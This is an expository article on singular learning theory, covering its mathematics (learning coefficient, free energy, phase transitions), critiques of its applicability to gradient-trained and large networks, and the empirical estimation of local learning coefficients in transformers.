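# Singular learning theory: what it says training favours, and its use in AI safety research

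## What singular learning theory predicts about which solutions are learned

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can compute the same function. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with students and collaborators since the late 1990s. Its central result is that, among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning gives most of the probability to those whose parameters can vary most freely without worsening the fit. Researchers at the nonprofit Timaeus, most of whom helped found the nonprofit Resolution in 2026, use the theory to study how structure forms inside networks during training, and to try to predict and steer which solutions training selects.

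A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss is the average error of its predictions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recalls that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, even a random one, so low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on new data. Yet the solutions that training finds usually do well on new data. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It matters for safety because two networks with the same training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any they trained on.

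### Regular and singular models

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings chosen before any data arrive. It then reweights each setting by how well it accounts for the data to get the posterior. The loss L(w) of a setting w is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each data point. After n samples, the posterior weight of w is therefore proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL(w)). After 10,000 samples, a loss that is higher by 0.01 reduces a setting's posterior weight by a factor of e^100.

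Classical statistics has a simple account of how the posterior behaves only for regular models. Watanabe (2013), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to tiny changes in the parameters. Where it is not positive definite, a tiny step in some direction has no first-order effect on the probabilities. A model that fails either condition is singular.

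Even a network with one hidden neuron breaks both. Suppose it computes f(x) = b·max(0, ax), where a is the incoming weight and b the outgoing one. Doubling a positive a and halving b does not change the output, so (a, b) = (1, 6), (2, 3) and (4, 1.5) all compute the same function, as does every other point on the curve ab = 6 where a is positive. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU, and the same rescaling works for each hidden neuron of any ReLU network.

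Different solutions have different kinds of freedom, which Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls the interesting fact in AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If rescaling were the only freedom, one could divide it out and carry on with classical methods. The little network also has solutions with a different kind of freedom. It computes the zero function when b = 0 and a is anything, or when a = 0 and b is anything. Those settings form two lines that cross at the origin, where one can change either a or b, but not both at once, and still compute the zero function. Degeneracy is the general word for freedom to move parameters away from a solution with little or no change in the loss.

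### The learning coefficient

To compare degeneracies one needs a number. Take a solution that minimises the loss in some region, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the settings in that region whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. In a regular model V(ε) shrinks as a fixed power of ε that depends only on the number of parameters. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the general law as ε goes to zero:

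V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, so many settings are almost as good as the best one.

Three excess-loss functions show the range, with a flat prior near the minimum.

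| Excess loss | Settings within ε of the minimum | λ | Volume shrinks, when ε shrinks a hundredfold, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of radius √ε | 1 | 100 |
| (u + v)² | a strip whose width is proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 10 |
| w⁴ | an interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | about 3.2 |

The disc is the regular case, in which the data determine both parameters. The strip also has two parameters, but only their sum affects the predictions, so a whole line of settings is optimal and λ is half as large as for the disc. The last case has a single optimal setting, but the loss is so flat near it that λ is half the value for w².

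All three have m = 1. Levine uses a²b² as an example with m = 2. Its minimum is the same pair of crossing lines as in the one-neuron network. Most of the near-optimal area lies along the two lines, which gives λ = 1/2, and the crossing contributes a factor of log(1/ε).

λ differs from flatness in the usual sense of low curvature, because curvature changes only the constant c, while λ is the exponent of ε. For example, 0.01w² is a very shallow bowl, and at a loose tolerance it contains more near-optimal settings than w⁴. Once ε falls below 0.0001, w⁴ contains more, and the ratio between the two volumes grows without limit as ε shrinks.

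For realistic loss functions, λ cannot be found from a picture. Watanabe's method uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)⋯. The change of coordinates also stretches volume, by a factor that behaves like |u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂⋯|. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives u₁²(1 + u₂²) with a stretching factor of |u₁|, so k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and λ = 2/2 = 1, which matches the value for the disc.

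When the region is a small neighbourhood of one solution, λ is that solution's local learning coefficient. Over a larger region, the exponent is the smallest coefficient among the best solutions, because the neighbourhoods of solutions with that coefficient shrink most slowly.

### From volumes to the free energy formula

The posterior weight of a region, before normalisation, is the integral of the prior times e^(−nL(w)) over that region. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of that weight, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Watanabe's main theorem describes how F behaves for large n.

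1. Take the best loss L in the region outside the integral. This leaves a factor e^(−nL) times the integral of the prior against e^(−n × excess loss).
2. The remaining exponential is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. Up to a constant factor, then, the integral equals the volume V(1/n), which by the volume law is about c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1).
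3. Take minus the logarithm.

The result is the free energy formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The omitted terms stay bounded as n grows. The first term measures fit, and the second penalizes complexity, as measured by λ.

The outline treats the loss on the actual dataset as equal to the average loss over all possible data. Most of the difficulty in proving the theorem comes from removing this simplification. On the set of optimal parameters, the natural scaling of the random fluctuations gives zero divided by zero. Watanabe shows that the change of coordinates that reveals λ also makes the scaled fluctuations well defined there. The classical counterpart of the free energy formula is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss near its minimum with a quadratic function. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) presents the formula as a generalisation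 of this approximation that still holds when the minimum is not unique or not quadratic.

For a regular model with d parameters, the near-optimal settings fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Substituting these gives nL + (d/2) log n, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have long used to choose between models. Each parameter adds half of log n to the penalty. This formula is invalid for neural networks, since they are not regular. For a network with a million parameters and a million samples, it would give a penalty of 6.9 per sample, which would rule out almost any large network. In singular models, λ is at most d/2 and can be far below it.

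The same coefficient, λ, controls how well the learner predicts new data. The expected loss on the next sample equals the expected increase in free energy from n samples to n + 1. The term λ log n grows by λ(log(n + 1) − log n), which is about λ/n. So if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected generalisation error, meaning the excess loss on new data, is about λ/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 samples, that is 0.005.

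This result concerns predictions averaged over the whole posterior. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that a single best-fitting parameter setting generally does worse in singular models. They compared the two on small networks by measuring the slope of generalisation error plotted against 1/n. Averaging over posterior samples of the last two layers gave a lower slope than a single setting in all four architectures tested, with differences ranging from slight (9.7 against 10.7) to large (0.8 against 2.0).

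### Origins and assumptions

Watanabe set the theory out in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and the 2013 paper extended the classical criterion to singular models. For years hardly anyone outside his circle worked on it. Murfet recalls in the AXRP interview that finding λ for a single small model could take as much algebraic geometry as a doctoral project. He and colleagues at the University of Melbourne wrote *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* as an invitation to deep learning researchers. They argued that the classical approximations fail, and huge networks generalise surprisingly well, for the same reason, which is that the networks' minima are degenerate.

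One of the paper's experiments tested whether λ rises with the complexity of what the network has to learn, as the theory predicts. The network had 21 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 10.5. For target functions built from three, four and five neurons, the estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. They increase in the predicted order, but each increase is smaller than the spread of about 0.025 in the first two estimates, so the result is weak support for the prediction.

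The theorems need several assumptions.

- The learner is Bayesian. It holds a full posterior, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training networks by small steps on random batches of data, ends at one setting. The next section takes up how much this gap matters.
- The loss is an analytic function of the parameters, which means that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks can violate this because of the kink in max(0, ·). In the 21-parameter experiment a smooth substitute for the ReLU gave nearly the same estimates.
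- The parameters lie in a bounded region and the prior is positive at the solutions. This is more than a formality. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, points out that Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, vanishes at singularities and pushes λ up to d/2 or more, which removes the advantage of degenerate solutions.
- Near the optimum, the variance of the log-probability ratio between the best setting and its neighbours is at most a constant times its mean. Without this the free energy behaves differently.
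- The model stays fixed while n goes to infinity. Practitioners tend to enlarge the network along with the dataset, and Watanabe concedes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network.

### Which solution the posterior selects

Granting the assumptions, the formula turns into a rule for comparing two solutions within one network. Give each its own region, with its own loss and local learning coefficient. To leading order, the posterior odds of A against B are

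e^(n(L_B − L_A)) × n^(λ_B − λ_A)

If the losses are equal, only the second factor remains. With n = 10,000, solution A is favoured by about 10,000 to 1 if its learning coefficient is lower by 1, and by 100 million to 1 if it is lower by 2. A modest difference in degeneracy therefore makes one solution nearly certain, and the preference strengthens with more data.

When the solution with the lower loss has the higher λ, which one is favoured depends on n, because the fit term grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only with log n. Suppose A has λ = 10, while B has λ = 50 and a loss lower by 0.01. B's advantage in fit is 0.01n and its extra penalty is 40 log n. At n = 10,000 these are 100 and 368, so A is overwhelmingly favoured. The two are equal at about n = 42,600, and above that B is favoured. At n = 50,000 the odds for B are about e^67 to 1. The odds shift abruptly, from 99 to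 1 for A to 99 to 1 for B within about a thousand samples.

This kind of switch is called a Bayesian phase transition. The bulk of the posterior jumps from one region of parameter space to another as n passes a critical value. In a regular model the posterior narrows around one point as data arrive, but a singular model can learn through a series of jumps, typically from simpler, less accurate solutions to more complex, more accurate ones. Watanabe sees this as a practical problem for AI alignment because the jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

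The theory also predicts that the posterior can keep favouring a simpler solution after a more complex one has begun to predict better. In the example, the expected loss on a new sample is L + λ/n for each solution, so B predicts better once 40/n falls below 0.01, at n = 4,000. The posterior stays with A for about another 38,000 samples because free energy adds up the prediction losses from the first sample onwards, including B's higher early losses.

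Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked the rule in a network small enough to work out by hand. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two internal dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and good solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons. The hexagon represents all six inputs, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The pentagon leaves out one input, which frees three parameters (two for the arrow and one for an offset), so its λ is lower by 3/2, at 7, but its loss is higher, at 0.0687. The formula puts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601. When the researchers sampled from the actual posterior, the switch appeared between 600 and 700.

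That close match depends on a term that the leading-order rule drops. Chen and colleagues included a constant of 2.75 that counts against the hexagon, because its longer arrows are less likely under the prior. Without it, the predicted switch comes at about n = 445, a quarter too early. In the equal-loss case above, a constant of that size would change the odds of 10,000 to 1 by a factor of about 16 in either direction, so the same solution would still be favoured. But if two solutions' coefficients differed by only 0.2, the constant could reverse their ranking. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning computer programs, presents such lower-order terms as likely to matter in its setting and λ as a starting point for the theory.

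## Judging whether the prediction holds for networks trained by gradient descent

The previous section's results concern a Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks with SGD. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Critics also doubt that a low λ implies a simple function and that networks are trained on enough data for λ to dominate.

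### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Watanabe's theorems alone don't determine which functions a given Bayesian learner will prefer. That depends on the learner's prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that determines which function each parameter setting computes, and the theorems hold for nearly any choice of the two. Using the theory to explain why networks generalise therefore requires further assumptions. The explanation would be that the posterior favours low λ, which means fewer effective parameters and so a simpler function, and that simpler functions predict new data better. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) denied that low λ implies a simple function.

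Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree up to four. It is trained on one data point, y = 1 at x = 1. The constant 1 and x⁴ both fit, and Skalse held that x⁴ has the lower λ, since its parameters can be changed in more directions without changing the function.

The example doesn't work, because λ is the same for the constant 1 and x⁴ if the data determine all five of the model's coefficients. Daniel Murfet's reply implies that these coefficients are θ1, θ2θ3, θ4θ5θ6 and so on, up to a product of five parameters. The model computes the constant 1 when θ1 equals 1 and each of the four products is zero, which takes one zero factor in each. Those five constraints leave ten parameters free. The model computes x⁴ when θ1 and three of the products are zero and the last product equals 1. That is also five constraints, so λ = 5/2 in both cases.

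The multiplicity m breaks the tie. A product of k parameters is zero when any one of them is zero, and the place where all k are zero adds k − 1 to m. This gives m = 11 for the constant and m = 7 for x⁴, so the posterior favours the constant by a factor of roughly (log n)⁴, or about 7,200 at n = 10,000. With only Skalse's single data point, every solution has λ = 1/2, because the loss depends on the sum of the coefficients and θ1 can always change that sum.

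His general point still holds, because some models do behave as he described. One example is f(x) = a + (1 − b³)x². At a = b = 0 it computes x², and the excess loss nearby behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. At a = 0 and b = 1 it computes the zero function, and the excess loss nearby is quadratic in both parameters, so λ = 1. Measured by λ, x² is therefore simpler than the zero function.

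Murfet conceded this in the discussion under the post. He said that λ measures complexity relative to a model. Each halving of the tolerated excess loss requires about λ more bits of precision in the parameters, and that number depends on how the model encodes the function. He then separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about, and here the theory only restates the problem. The expected error of a parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior is about L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best setting and ν is another quantity, the singular fluctuation. We would still need to explain why L₀, λ and ν are all small for networks trained on natural data.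 Skalse replied that he could not have put his own criticism better.

Skalse nevertheless expects low λ and simplicity to go together in neural networks, and other participants offered reasons. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and a network with four learns them. The spare neuron can duplicate another and split the output weight with it in any proportion, or it can have zero output weight, which leaves its incoming weights free to vary. The weights lack this freedom if the target needs all four neurons. ReLU networks with one input also show this kind of freedom. Their graph is a line with kinks, and when two neighbouring pieces line up, the hidden kink between them can move without changing the function. Skalse accepted that such arguments could probably be turned into proofs. But they depend on the assumption that small networks describe the world well, which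 he thinks still needs explaining.

His own explanation doesn't use λ. He says that if parameters are drawn at random, the probability of getting a function f falls roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest program that computes f. On his account, training with SGD resembles drawing at random from all the parameter settings near the origin that fit the data, so it usually finds a simple function. One commenter objected that this doesn't explain the preference for simple functions either, because it attributes the preference to the parameter-function map without explaining why the map has it.

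Some theorists have tried to connect λ with program length directly. *Programs as Singularities* places the codes of Turing machines (idealised computers) in a continuous space of noisy codes, and finds that two programs with the same outputs can have different local geometry, depending on how errors in the code spread. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) applies Watanabe's free energy results to Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight. Neither paper removes Skalse's objection for ordinary networks, whose parameters aren't program codes.

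### Does SGD behave like Bayesian learning?

Skalse, a critic of the theory, considers gradient descent and Bayesian sampling empirically similar, and his alternative depends on that similarity. Murfet, who defends the theory, replied that he probably sees a bigger difference between them. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has measured λ in small networks with Nina Panickssery, argued in the same discussion that many people underrate the difference. Networks that could learn a general rule for modular addition still sometimes memorise the examples, and he sees no way to explain that if SGD samples from the posterior.

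SGD follows one path through parameter space and can only reach solutions on that path. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points to another mismatch. Watanabe's results describe a growing dataset, whereas SGD moves over the loss surface of one fixed dataset, which may have different singularities. One sceptic in the online debate understood why SGD would drift towards broad basins but saw no mechanism that would attract it to the singular points where several valleys of low loss meet. Mathematicians have shown that SGD converges to singular solutions in models with a quadratic parameterisation, which partly answers this objection. They did not use singular learning theory, and nobody has extended the result to networks in general.

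The toy model of superposition, the six-input network from the previous section, allows a direct comparison between SGD and the posterior. Chen and colleagues sampled the network's posterior and also trained it with SGD, holding the data fixed and looking for jumps during training. The runs lingered near the same polygon arrangements that organise the posterior, then dropped from one to another. With each drop, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. The posterior also moves towards lower loss and higher λ as n increases. Chen and colleagues conjecture that jumps during training have Bayesian counterparts.

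This evidence is encouraging but limited. Any successful training run lowers the loss, so only the rise in λ tests the theory. Even if SGD and the Bayesian posterior change in the same direction, that doesn't establish that SGD ends in each arrangement as often as the posterior odds predict. The network also has only 18 parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD training.

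Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive the relationship between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material such as rock, in which a fluid spreads only through connected pores. Degenerate regions of the loss surface affect how easily the parameters can move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker find that, under reasonable training settings, the distribution SGD settles into locally is a tempered posterior with a correction for accessibility. Tempering means the data count for more or less than in ordinary Bayesian updating, as if the sample size n were multiplied by a constant. The correction matters because a region can have a large volume, and so a high posterior probability, but few paths by which SGD can enter it.

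Hennick and De Baerdemacker also report experiments on several models and datasets that support the diffusion picture and the match with the posterior. The result covers plain SGD, and only where a local steady state exists. Because it is local, it describes how SGD spreads out within a part of parameter space, but not which part a run reaches. Comparing two distant solutions, such as an honest and a deceptive policy with equal training loss, depends mainly on which part the run reaches.

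Grokking provides a test with two clearly different solutions. A network that groks fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Each network has one hidden layer of K neurons, which square their inputs. In the main experiment, p was 53, so there were 2,809 possible pairs of numbers to add, and K was 1,024. The researchers ran it with 100 random seeds and estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training, using only the training data.

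Training accuracy rose to its maximum almost at once. The LLC peaked and then declined, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply during the decline. One would expect this if SGD moved from a memorising solution to a more degenerate one that generalises. A standard measure of curvature followed the LLC through the transition. Afterwards, curvature rose again while the LLC kept falling, so the LLC wasn't simply measuring flatness.

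The paper's formulas support this reading less well than its curves do. For memorising solutions they give a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,780 to 27,100 here. For the solution that generalises they give K(3p − 1)/2, or about 80,900. Taken at face value, these figures imply that memorisation is favoured. They aren't really comparable, though, because the memorisation formula holds the hidden layer fixed and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also treat the larger figure as a reference value, which drops if the solution uses fewer distinct neurons. The solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons for its λ to fall below 27,100. Yet in their experiments the final LLC grew in proportion to K, which they take as a sign that wider networks aren't just using a small solution with redundant neurons.

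The evidence that grokking lowers λ comes from measurement. The cause of the drop is uncertain because the network was also trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that can itself push a network from one solution to another. Cullen and colleagues distinguish how solutions rank, which λ determines, from when SGD moves between them, which depends on the dynamics of optimisation. They leave open how the two are linked in theory.

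Murfet thought in 2026 that the relative posterior probabilities of regions would turn out to govern the statistics of SGD runs to a significant degree, but he said the work to establish this had not yet been done.

### Do the asymptotics apply to large networks?

Even if SGD were perfectly Bayesian, the free energy formula would still be an approximation for large n in a fixed model, and modern networks have enormous numbers of parameters. Vaintrob thinks this is where the theory fails. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), he accepts that the formula is right for any given network once n is large enough, but objects that in the worst case the n required grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

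He adds that singularities are fragile. The function w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding a tiny multiple of w² raises λ to 1/2. For w⁴ + 0.01w², the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as if λ were still 1/4 until the tolerance falls to about 0.0001, which corresponds to n of about 10,000. The true exponent of 1/2 applies only beyond that point. Real losses contain many small terms like this, so the λ that algebraic geometry assigns to a network may apply only at a scale that no dataset reaches.

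One of Vaintrob's two examples is modular addition with a squared-error loss, which physicists have analysed with mean-field theory, a method that replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are an independent sample from one fixed distribution, and the network gets the right answer because the errors average out. The leading term of the free energy then comes from an integral over that distribution. Its coefficient is irrational and no single singularity controls it, whereas λ in Watanabe's theory is always rational. Vaintrob reports that experiments using SGD with added noise, which approximates Bayesian sampling, confirm the mean-field predictions.

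The other example approximates a weight matrix from a real network by a product of two matrices. How hard this is depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. If some of them are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero, the theory gives the right free energy. In real networks, most of them follow a power law in which the i-th value is about i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so no clear gap separates large values from negligible ones. At α = 0.4, the thousandth value exceeds the next by only 0.04%. Vaintrob says that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

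His later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, uses a case where the singularity is exact. A network with one input, 128 hidden neurons and the smooth activation function tanh has to learn the function that is zero everywhere. Vaintrob put its λ at 64. He broke the network's output into increasingly wiggly components. The squared size of the k-th falls off roughly as e^(−π√k), and a component has no influence on the posterior if its squared size is much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Each component that matters adds at most 1/2 to the effective λ, and only odd k occur. By this count, an effective λ of 64 needs about 6 × 10²¹ samples.

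Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that the true λ is far lower than 64, and Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email. Shrinking all the incoming weights together suppresses the wiggly components very quickly, which creates many more near-optimal settings than Vaintrob had counted. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ for wide networks. With one input, one output and H hidden neurons, the bound is √(H/2), which is 8 for 128 neurons.

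Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that his main point stands. The correction matters a lot at this size, because an effective λ of 8 needs only about 40 million samples by the same count. But the requirement grows quickly with width. For 10,000 hidden neurons, the bound on λ is about 71, which gives around 10²³ samples. Gerraty objected that the growth depends on the activation function. In a two-layer linear network, and under some conditions in a ReLU network, λ doesn't depend on width, so the amount of data needed wouldn't either. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. His argument is therefore strong for wide tanh networks, but it hasn't been shown to hold for every architecture.

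The same issue came up in the comments on a 2026 post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A commenter working on a related proof with Vaintrob objected that the theory studies the limit of infinite data, the opposite of having more parameters than data. Murfet answered that this oversimplifies, since most of the theory's mathematics deals with finite samples. He added that every asymptotic expansion drops some terms, including the Laplace approximation that scientists use routinely. He thinks theory alone can't establish how large a sample must be for an expansion to be useful, so one has to run experiments.

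In reply, the commenter asked whether the terms that the theory treats as leading, nL and λ log n, are larger than the ones it drops. The commenter guessed that networks usually start to generalise correctly at a smaller n than the one at which those terms become dominant, and held this guess weakly for most reasonable cases and strongly for extremely wide networks. If the guess is right, ranking solutions by λ becomes accurate only at a larger n than networks need to generalise, so it can't explain what they learn.

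The commenter also described a learner that accepts any parameters whose outputs fall within a fixed tolerance of the labels. Solutions then fill whole regions of parameter space. The volume of such a region doesn't shrink to zero with ε, so λ is 0 for every region, and their ranking under the posterior depends on the constant terms that the formula omits.

The commenter also did not accept that only experiments can show when the expansion is valid. One can estimate the dropped terms or work out special cases exactly, and an experiment may not be measuring λ.

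The experiments so far don't settle whether the prediction holds for large models. Murfet had earlier cited the toy model of superposition, where the formula works at a few hundred samples, but even there the close match depended on a constant term that the leading-order rule drops. Vaintrob concedes that singularities can explain the measurements in models with around 20 parameters, such as the toy model, and in shallow quadratic networks, such as the grokking networks, so neither result counts against his position. Murfet said in 2023 that it was an open question whether the asymptotics remain informative for language models.

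In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob argues that estimates of λ measure how much freedom the parameters have at a particular n, whether or not a singularity is the source. He considers that quantity well-founded and relevant to generalisation, and doesn't conclude that researchers should stop estimating λ. But he objects to calling the quantity the learning coefficient, which is a property of the limit as n goes to infinity.

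## Measuring the learning coefficient and following it through training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so the values in this debate are estimates. Most come from a method that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The method samples parameter settings near those of a trained network and measures how much higher their loss is, on average, than the trained network's.

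### How the estimator works

1. Choose a checkpoint w*, a copy of the network's parameters from some point in training.
2. Define a probability distribution over nearby settings w, proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours low loss, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly. The second penalises distance from the checkpoint, and γ is the localisation strength.
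3. Draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters slightly towards higher probability, using the gradient on a small batch of data, and adds random noise.
4. Compute λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*).

With nβ = 1,000 and an average loss rise of 0.05, λ̂ is 50.

The formula follows from the volume law. When m = 1, the law implies that the density of settings at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Sampling multiplies this density by e^(−nβε), which gives a gamma distribution for ε with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ recovers λ.

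This leaves out the localisation term. When the loss is quadratic, including it means that a direction with curvature μ adds exactly ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ) to the estimate. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with μ = 10 adds 0.495, close to the ½ it contributes to λ. One with μ = 0.001 adds only 0.005. So the estimator counts directions whose curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and mostly misses the rest.

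### Choosing the settings

In theory β doesn't affect the result, because the factor nβ compensates for it. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, which Watanabe's 2013 paper justifies. For a million samples this makes nβ about 72,000. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues could not get stable estimates with this β for the language models they studied, so they used nβ = 30. They acknowledge that estimates vary with the temperature and that researchers don't fully understand its role. In the quadratic case, a lower nβ leaves fewer directions steep enough to count, which may partly explain the variation. This fits Vaintrob's view that the estimates measure freedom at a particular scale.

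The other settings can each go wrong in two ways.

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The chain of samples doesn't settle, and λ̂ is too low | The chain becomes unstable, and λ̂ is too high or the computation fails |
| Number of steps | The loss is still rising when sampling stops, and λ̂ is too low | Only computing time is lost |
| Localisation strength γ | The chain drifts away, possibly to a region of lower loss | The penalty drowns out the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the network's geometry |

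Lau and colleagues consider step size the most important setting. They recommend a step size at which a slower sampling method, which accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error, would accept 90–95% of steps. They also advise running the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding everything before that. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be seriously too low. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) says the aim in choosing γ is to sample a region large enough to capture the minimum but too small to include its neighbours.

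A negative estimate is an obvious sign of failure, since λ is always positive. It means the samples had a lower average loss than the checkpoint, either because the checkpoint wasn't near a minimum or because the chain moved to a lower one. A smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ can prevent negative estimates, but each can also stop the chain from exploring properly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume that needs few samples and no localisation term.

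### Checking the estimates

Deep linear networks offer the best test of the estimates because Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact learning coefficients. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function in between. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks for each order of magnitude. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values, both at the true parameters and at minima that SGD had found. Some runs failed because their chains diverged.

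This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but Lau and colleagues drew their recommended settings largely from experience with these same networks. They also ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last tenth, whereas later studies of language models have often used 100 or 200 steps.

The exact value isn't known for ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues interpret only differences between estimates made under the same conditions. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The estimates can therefore distinguish between solutions with the same training loss, and they differ in the direction the theory predicts.

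### Stages in the training of transformers

Researchers can estimate the LLC at many checkpoints and compare the resulting curve with what the network is learning. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs of x and y from a new linear rule, which the network had to infer in order to predict y for further values of x.

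They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages for each model.

| Model and stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | The model predicted from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and the LLC fell |
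| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| Language 5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | The model learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, which is zero |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–320,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, many normalisation weights went to zero, and the LLC fell |
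| Regression 5 | From 320,000 | No significant change found |

Previous-token heads and induction heads are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Together they let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early on, a previous-token head marks "Lovelace" as the token that followed "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, an induction head uses that information to raise the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

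Hoogland and colleagues confirmed the stages with measurements that don't involve the LLC. The language model's outputs matched the frequencies of token pairs in the data most closely around the end of stage 1. Deleting positional information started to raise the loss in stage 2. Scores for attention patterns showed the previous-token heads strengthening over stages 3 and 4 and the induction heads appearing in stage 4, when the model also got better at using earlier text. Training runs with other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature didn't clearly show the boundaries between stages.

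This evidence is somewhat weaker because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes to match them, using measurements chosen for each model. Long stretches of training are likely to contain some interesting change, and they found none in the last stage of each model. They also don't claim that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure, and the 2025 journal version dropped "Drives" from the title.

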